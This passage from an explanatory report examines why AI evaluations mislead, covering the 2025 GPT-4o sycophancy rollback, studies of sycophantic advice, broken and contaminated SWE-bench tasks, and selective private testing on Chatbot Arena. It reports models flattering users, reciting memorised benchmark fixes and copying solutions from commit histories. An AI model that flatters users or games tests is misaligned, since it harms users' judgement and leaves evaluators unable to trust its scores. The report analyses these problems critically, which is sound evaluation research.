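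However, users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds overall, mainly because of the feeds with added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. The feed with added news had both the largest estimated effect on polarisation and the largest negative effect on users' experience. Even with a better metric, a platform would have to decide whether that effect on polarisation mattered more than users' experience.

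### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies face a similar problem when people rate answers about themselves. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

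OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

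An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the candid answer comes out 0.5 points ahead (1.4 to 0.9). If they make up 50%, the flattering answer comes out 0.5 points ahead (1.5 to 1). Training then pushes the model towards flattery in similar cases, even though both signals score the answers as before.

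The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so exactly how much they contributed to the problem is unknown.

Before release, the combined model generally did well in *offline evaluations*, which OpenAI runs on fixed sets of prompts without real users. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training, so a good result was weak evidence that the training had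 worked as intended.

Expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, came closest to noticing the problem. Some said that the model felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to delay the update because of a few people's impressions when the numbers looked good. It went ahead, and later called this "the wrong call".

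By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It then changed its release process, promising to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try certain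 models early. The sycophancy tests address the fault OpenAI had just found. Acting on qualitative warnings is more useful against faults that nobody has thought to measure, but it depends on managers being willing to delay a product that scores well.

### What sycophantic answers do to users

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers endorsed users' actions on average 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged against the writer every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

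This second test can only detect errors in the writer's favour, because the forum had not sided with the writer in any of the posts. Any disagreement with the forum therefore counted as sycophancy, and a model that judged at random would have scored about 50%. The test would be more informative if it also included posts where the forum supported the writer. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer models.

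They then studied the effects on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

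Participants who got the supportive answers were more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Making the tone warmer or more mechanical did not significantly change these effects, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the answer.

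People also preferred the answers that had these effects. In an earlier version of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the model 6–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The figures were similar for imagined and real conflicts. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by users' ratings would pick the sycophantic one.

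However, developers rarely have to choose between a flattering chatbot and a harshly critical one. The alternative in the live experiment was a chatbot instructed to find the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which many people would dislike talking to even if they valued honesty. The experiments included neither a balanced chatbot nor a group that received no advice, so they don't show how much of the difference between support and criticism comes from support making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. People might also rate a balanced chatbot as highly as a flattering one.

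The live conversations are also weaker evidence that the chatbot distorted people's judgement. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had already decided that the writer was wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, so they cannot show whether people actually apologised, or whether they would still prefer the flattering chatbot after using it for months.

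Users may have trouble correcting the problem through their ratings, because someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion has no reason to give it a thumbs-down. When participants described their chatbot in their own words, those who had talked to the sycophantic one were about as likely as the others to call it objective or fair. In the experiment that varied the supposed source of the answer, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

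## Flawed tests and leaked answers: the SWE-bench coding benchmarks

A coding benchmark can mislead if its tests are flawed or if its tasks have been online with their solutions for years, even though running a model's code to check whether it works seems safer than relying on user ratings. Both problems affected SWE-bench, which AI companies treated as the standard measure of coding ability for about two years. Customers paid attention to the scores too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

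### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each task in SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, starts with an *issue*, a bug report or feature request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. The projects' developers had already resolved each issue with a *pull request*, a proposed code change that included tests. The AI model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code without seeing the tests.

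A program runs two sets of tests on the result. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one change, often after a long discussion, and had no reason to make them fair to someone who had read only the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, in which the issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to add a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see.

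OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such tasks. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers rated how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, both on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other major faults. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

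The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. It also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The reviewers expected only 45 of the 500 remaining tasks to take a developer more than an hour.

### Tests that reject correct work

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It was unclear whether the models or the benchmark had reached a limit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In 59.4% of these tasks, they found faults serious enough to make the task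 extremely difficult or impossible, even for an excellent programmer.

Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had *narrow tests*, which pass only solutions written in a particular way. One task was to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds, to the diagrams made by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem without using this name fails, because the test file crashes before checking anything.

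Another 18.8% had *wide tests*, which check for work that the issue never mentions. For example, a pull request in sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three problems in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of audited tasks had other faults.

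These percentages give a rough *fair ceiling*, the highest score a model could reach by good programming alone. The 59.4% figure covers 82 of the 138 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If good programming alone never passes those 82 tasks and the other 418 are fair, the ceiling is 83.6%. It is reasonable to treat the 418 as fair, since o3 consistently passed 362 of them. Treating the 82 as impossible is a little too strict, because a model might happen to choose the function name a test requires, such as `get_annotation`.

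The best score was therefore within three points of the ceiling. As with wrong answer keys, the flawed tasks mattered more as scores rose. They could account for at most a quarter of GPT-4o's failures when it scored 33.2% in 2024, but they could account for 86% of the failures of a model that scored 80.9%.

### Models that remember the answer

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points of the score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

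One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced a parameter with that name in about version 4.1. A memorised fix saves a model some work on a fair task, but it may be the only reliable way to pass an unfair one like this. A better programmer who didn't know Django's history could easily have scored lower.

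To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the developers' fix. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details from memory, and could change its approach as it went. An AI judge rated how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

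All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave details of the task's description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix when given part of one sentence.

The published example for Claude is less convincing. Claude quoted word for word several lines of code and a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the fix deletes these lines, so they are still in the code that every model receives at the start of the task. Claude had clearly memorised part of Astropy, but this would have given it little advantage on the benchmark.

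OpenAI did not say how many tasks produced strong evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much contamination raised scores. A model may also recall less in a normal attempt than under persistent questioning, so the `edit_only` case, which came from a normal attempt, is more informative. OpenAI still concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

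### The replacement fails its own audit

The data company Scale AI had built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less prone to contamination. Its public version has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also adopted it for its public dashboard, as the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. When OpenAI ran its memory probes on the new benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model recited a complete fix.

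The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an online forum user warned people not to switch to Pro. The user had audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and thought Pro was much worse than Verified. The tests often barely checked the requested feature. One task asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests preserved an old bug, so a model had to make "is not one of" mean the same as "is one of" to pass. A second user audited the full set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

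Over eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, more than four months after the forum post, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task.

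The agents' review identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The real share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

### Errors in both directions

A single figure for broken tasks combines errors that lower scores with errors that raise them. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions cause correct work to fail, so models look worse than they are. (OpenAI now uses "overly strict tests" for narrow tests and "underspecified prompts" for wide tests.) *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass and the model looks better than it is.

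Only errors that cause correct work to fail lower the fair ceiling. The table separates these from other errors, using the main problem each review gave for a task. The last two rows are calculations from OpenAI's figures.

| Share of SWE-bench Pro | AI agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| All broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Faults that reject correct work | 23.3% | 24.7% |
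| Fair ceiling | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews differed mostly on lenient tests. Their figures for faults that reject correct work were only 1.4 points apart, and both were close to the upper end of the second forum user's estimate. The breakdown by type of fault is approximate because the engineers often found several problems in the same task.

OpenAI's earlier audit of Verified examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could hardly have detected lenient tests. Models tend to pass tests that accept bad code, which would have kept most of those tasks out of the sample.

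In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the errors that this method misses. They collected 11,041 patches (code changes) that had passed Verified's tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. They then had a language model write additional tests in two stages. In the first, it wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. In the second, it wrote plausible but wrong fixes, then wrote tests to catch the ones that still passed.

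The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and found weaknesses about as often, even though Pro was much harder for the models.

Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable, because a stricter test can introduce the same fault that OpenAI had found. In the paper's main example, the issue asks for a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a password that isn't text, and 25 patches that had passed the original tests fail it. The paper's summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call the new test too wide. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent such faults by loosening tests that depended on details of the original fix.

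Earlier studies produced lower estimates. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), one study of three systems on Verified found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong on average. The two studies covered different agents and used different checks, so the true rate for current models is uncertain. Errors in each direction may partly cancel out in a model's total score, but not necessarily equally for every model, so small differences in rank are unreliable.

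### Scores above the fair ceiling

By June 2026, the best models had passed both ceilings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5 a score of 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro. Even if Mythos 5 solved every fair task on Verified, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered unfair. The same calculation for Pro gives between 26 and 36 unfair tasks.

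A model may pass an unfair test because it remembers the answer, but it could also pass through skill. It might use the style of the surrounding code to guess which function name the project's developers would choose. By examining the sympy function closely, it might find and fix the two problems that nobody had mentioned. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. A score above the ceiling doesn't prove that a model cheated, but the additional points are poor evidence of better programming.

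Some models cheated on SWE-bench Pro by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after discovering this.

In April 2026, Anthropic tested how much memorisation contributed to the scores of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had Claude compare every patch with the developers' fix and estimate the probability that the model had memorised the fix. Signs of memorisation included copied comments and identical code where other solutions would have worked. Anthropic removed a task if any attempt by any of the models looked memorised, then recalculated the scores.

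Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified and 77.8% on Pro, 13.1 and 24.4 points ahead of Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. When a filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, these leads shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview also seemed to have memorised some of the harder tasks that the filter removed. In one case, it worked out and tested its own solution, then replaced it with helper functions identical to the developers'.

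This is good evidence that copied solutions do not explain most of the improvement. The filter works less well for a case like `edit_only`, in which a model remembers one name and writes the rest of the code itself. Every passing solution has to use that name, so its presence does not show that the model remembered it.

### How much of the improvement was real

Better programming could explain most of the rise on SWE-bench Pro. A model can go from 23.3% to about 75% without passing any task whose tests reject correct solutions, so only the last few points need another explanation. Lenient tests may have helped some models, but the same tests were in place at the start of the eight months.

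Scores on other tests were also rising. In Anthropic's June figures, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a newer benchmark whose tasks come from the projects' maintainers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. FrontierCode's tasks also derive from public pull requests, so they could be contaminated too. Still, flaws shared by two SWE-bench versions cannot explain gains on a benchmark with different tasks and grading.

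OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the verdict. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, far behind Mythos 5. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the retraction coincided with the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Shortly after the rival model Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI's, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported that online critics had accused the company of changing the exam because it was losing.

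The timing is awkward, but others had found the same faults. The forum users had no obvious stake in the outcome, Yu and colleagues had found weak tests in both benchmarks, and Anthropic reported signs of memorisation while it was in the lead. OpenAI had also helped create Verified, so its first audit was partly a criticism of its own work.

The more serious problem is that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores with the broken tasks excluded. In the most extreme case, Mythos 5 would have passed every task whose tests reject correct work, and GPT-5.5 would have passed none of them. The remaining tasks would then contribute only 56 or 57 points to Mythos 5's score on the full benchmark, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 58.6. That case is very unlikely given the results of Anthropic's memory filter, but a list of the broken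 tasks would settle the question.

### What came next

By late 2026, no single benchmark had replaced SWE-bench. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, also has models fix real projects but grades their work differently. Project maintainers write criteria for whether they would accept the code, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

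The new version also separates the models better. Scores for five leading models from different companies spanned 7.6 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 21.2 points on version 2.0. However, Cognition sells its own coding agent. AI models also graded some of the original benchmark's criteria, according to Anthropic's description, so the grades can contain errors that ordinary tests would not produce.

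Other developers have tried to avoid public code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of tasks from private code that companies use and have licensed to Specific Labs. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score in September, 38.8%. Private code makes contamination much less likely, but the benchmark has only ten tasks. Each system attempted every task eight times, which reduces the effect of luck on each task but not the effect of the choice of tasks. If each task were either always or never solved, the standard error would be about 15 points.

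ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, avoids vague instructions in another way, by giving an AI agent a working program that it can run but not read, together with the manual. The agent must write new code that behaves the same way. The original program defines the right answer, but Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program itself scored below 90% on their tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a separate set of 50 tasks that the company has since built, with more checks for fairness and for ways to cheat.

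AI companies also report scores on internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it published a score of 73.1% on one of these, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but did not say what the tasks were or how it had checked them. Ganhotra argues that anyone who publishes a score, even from a private test, should explain how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed and how they looked for leaks. This would help, but outsiders would have to trust the explanation. The forum users could check SWE-bench Pro themselves because its tasks were public, which also made them easier for models to memorise.

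## Choosing the best of many entries: the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Models can memorise the answers to SWE-bench because its tasks stay the same. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in May 2023, avoids this by letting visitors ask their own questions. Two anonymous models answer each question, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. By May 2025, visitors had cast more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena (2025).

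Chatbot Arena has no answer key to memorise, but developers can still raise their scores by privately entering many versions of a model and publishing only the one voters like best.

### From votes to scores

Arena ranks models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians also use to rank players in sports and games. It gives each AI model a positive strength, θ, and assumes that model i beats model j with this probability:

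P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

The operators fit the strengths to all the votes at once, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. They then convert each strength to a score on a scale like the one used for chess ratings:

Score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) · ln θ

The expected win rate depends only on the gap between two models' scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the votes between them, and a model 10 points ahead should win 51.4%. If a model's opponents are about as good as it is, the standard error of its score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

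### The luckiest of 27

Suppose a company privately enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and each collects about 1,200 votes, which gives each score a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The top version will therefore look about 20 points better than it is, and its lead over the others will be entirely due to chance.

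The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of entries. Under the same assumptions, publishing the better of two entries adds about 6 points, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 50 about 22.

New votes reduce the error, because chance is as likely to lower the model's score in them as to raise it. If the published version collects another 2,000 votes and is scored on old and new votes together, the 20-point error shrinks to about 7.5 points. The bias disappears if the operators discard the old votes.

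This calculation assumes that the 27 errors are independent. That should be nearly true on Arena, where different people judge each version on different questions. On a fixed benchmark, all the versions answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, so one version is less likely to score well above the others by luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated.

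Pooling all the questions can overstate the correlation between versions of a model. In one family of small models, the correlation was about 0.90 across the pooled questions, but only 0.46 for the average score used to rank the versions. That average gave GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, the same weight as MMLU, with 14,042. GSM8K therefore contributed 91% of the chance variation, and the versions' answers were much less alike there than on MMLU.

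### Private entries before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that large companies were testing many private versions of their models on the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they used Cohere's models in their experiments. Between January and March 2025, the researchers repeatedly sampled the site and asked anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second. Another 16 private Meta models were on a separate leaderboard for questions about images.

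Models sometimes give the wrong answer when asked who made them, so the counts are approximate. The researchers also had no access to the private scores, so they could not check whether Meta had published its highest-scoring model.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and large companies entered more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone could test multiple versions, which suggests its earlier policy had not made this clear. Equal access would also not remove the bias, because a company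 that enters more versions still has more chances to get a lucky score.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by entering the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, under two names. It scored 1052 under one and 1069 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But the result still supports the researchers' argument, because a company that could choose to publish the higher score would gain several places without improving its model.

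They also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Voters probably did prefer one version, because the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. The confidence intervals overlap slightly here too, but that does not rule out a real difference.

### Why the two sides' estimates differ

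The size of the advantage from private testing was the most disputed number. An early version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported a simulated gain of 100 points or more. LMArena objected that this depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the entries varied. In the latest version of the simulation, testing 20 entries privately gives a gain of about 50 points. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

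LMArena's estimate covers luck alone, while the simulation by Singh and colleagues covers versions that really differ in how often they win votes. With 50 equally good versions and a standard error of 6.3 points, the winner's expected advantage is about 14 points, close to the 11 that LMArena reported.

In one of their illustrations, the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 27 versions and 3,000 votes each, the winner would score about 42 points above the average version. By the formula for normal errors, about 38 of those points would be real and the other 4 would be luck, which fresh votes would remove.

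Singh and colleagues count the whole advantage as bias. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The 38 points accurately describe what voters prefer. But the comparison is unfair to a rival that enters a single version, which would on average get none of this advantage even if its models were, as a group, just as good. The 38 points also show improvement only in winning votes. Whether the chosen version is better in other ways depends on what voters reward.

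### Learning what voters ask

Companies also receive data from the site, including the questions visitors asked their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received a combined 29.7%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the largest companies often had several of them.

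This data could help a company prepare because many questions recur. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January. The site's users also have particular interests. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

To see how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, varying only the share of that data in the training material. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each version beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and how it scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that has little in common with Arena conversations.

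| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replied that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it uses fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation describes existing models, but training that raises one score may not raise the other by as much. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve answers to Arena-style questions, as rated by an AI judge, but not how many points a company would gain on the leaderboard.

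The MMLU scores suggest that the extra training did not add general knowledge, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and people use chatbots for much more than that. A model that learned from Arena conversations might also have become better at ordinary conversations elsewhere. Questions from people who do not visit the site would test this more fairly.

Singh and colleagues also criticised how the site retired models. In March and April 2025, 205 of its 243 public models took part in very few battles, although the operators had listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, but the mix of questions changes: the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. LMArena promised to mark clearly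 which models it had retired.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of tuning to voters' taste became public in April 2025, after Meta released Llama 4. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked high on the leaderboard was different from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the site, and said they would tighten their rules.

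More votes would not have fixed this problem. Even if voters had preferred the customised model by exactly the margin its score implied, people choosing a model to download would still have been misled. The operators can measure luck by comparing a version's score before and after its release, but they can measure the effect of customisation only by entering both versions and comparing their scores.

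A model tuned to win votes may also be better in ways that matter to users, because people vote for clear explanations and for answers that address their question. But visitors usually judge an answer shortly after reading it and may not check whether it is true. Their votes, like thumbs-up ratings, can reward sycophancy.

Arena can partly correct for some preferences by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began turning some ordinary chats on the site into battles in March 2026. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier answers in the conversation. It added a term for each effect so that neither would count towards a model's score.

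Subtracting the effect of an answer's position works well, because position has nothing to do with quality. This is harder to do for length or style, because subtracting the whole effect of length could penalise models for being informative. The operators also cannot subtract a preference they have not noticed.

### New rules

In May 2025, the leaderboard's operators promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to keep the mark until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release. They also promised a public list of retired models. In September 2025, they replaced the rule on provisional scores with a broader one that covers every model tested anonymously before release. Each model's score is now "preliminary" until the model has collected "enough" fresh votes, a number the rule does not specify.

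Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, also allows a developer to publish a score up to two weeks before the model's public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the scored and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These requirements address the Maverick problem. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

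Neither version limits the number of private entries or requires developers to publish their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for both, and considered it most urgent to stop companies from choosing which scores to make public. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside over 400 public models. The operators argue that these tests help companies decide what to release and let the public try new models early. Companies might enter fewer unreleased models if every poor result became public. But the operators could publish only the number of versions behind each score, and readers could then estimate how much luck might have contributed.

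In May 2025, the operators said they would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it. But in their 2026 policy, they promise to release only "a fraction of the data".

### A crowded leaderboard

By late 2026, the leading models were so close together that even a little luck could change their order. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the leaderboard, gives the scores for 16–22 November:

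| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 |
| 18 (tied) | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1490 |

Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that the top model would beat the one in 18th place in just 55% of votes.

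Even a large number of votes does not always settle which model ranks higher. In early September, the top two models scored 1507 and 1505, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points, according to IT之家. They had almost 100,000 votes between them. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of votes, so their order hardly matters to anyone choosing between them.

In a ranking this crowded, private testing could noticeably change a model's place. If a company picked the best of 27 equally good versions after 3,000 votes each, luck would add about 13 points on average, enough to lift a model from tenth place in the November ranking to about third. By the time the model had 30,000 votes, the advantage would have shrunk to little more than one point. The "preliminary" mark is therefore useful if the operators keep it long enough and readers pay attention to it.

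The equal scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are more surprising, because Anthropic's models had improved greatly at coding since Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard in February. Voters may like how Opus 4.6 writes, or many of their questions may now be too easy to separate the two models. Arena's scale has no maximum, but if both answers are excellent, voters choose by taste or chance and the scores converge. The scores can then stop reflecting progress, as they do on a saturated benchmark.

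In November 2025, the operators tried to get around this by introducing a ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts, which they said separated models more sharply. In June 2026, they also launched Agent Arena, which ranks AI agents by what happens as people work with them, such as whether users download the files an agent produces.

These new metrics can also reward the wrong thing. Agent Arena's "steerability" score originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake immediately after a user pointed it out. Agents that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score well, and an agent that made none earned no credit. In September 2026, the operators changed the score to count every turn they could judge.

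### Whether rankings outlast scores

Researchers had worried about similar problems long before Chatbot Arena. They test thousands of models on the same benchmark and keep the ideas that score well, so the winners may suit the test better than the task it represents. ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was an obvious place to look for this effect.

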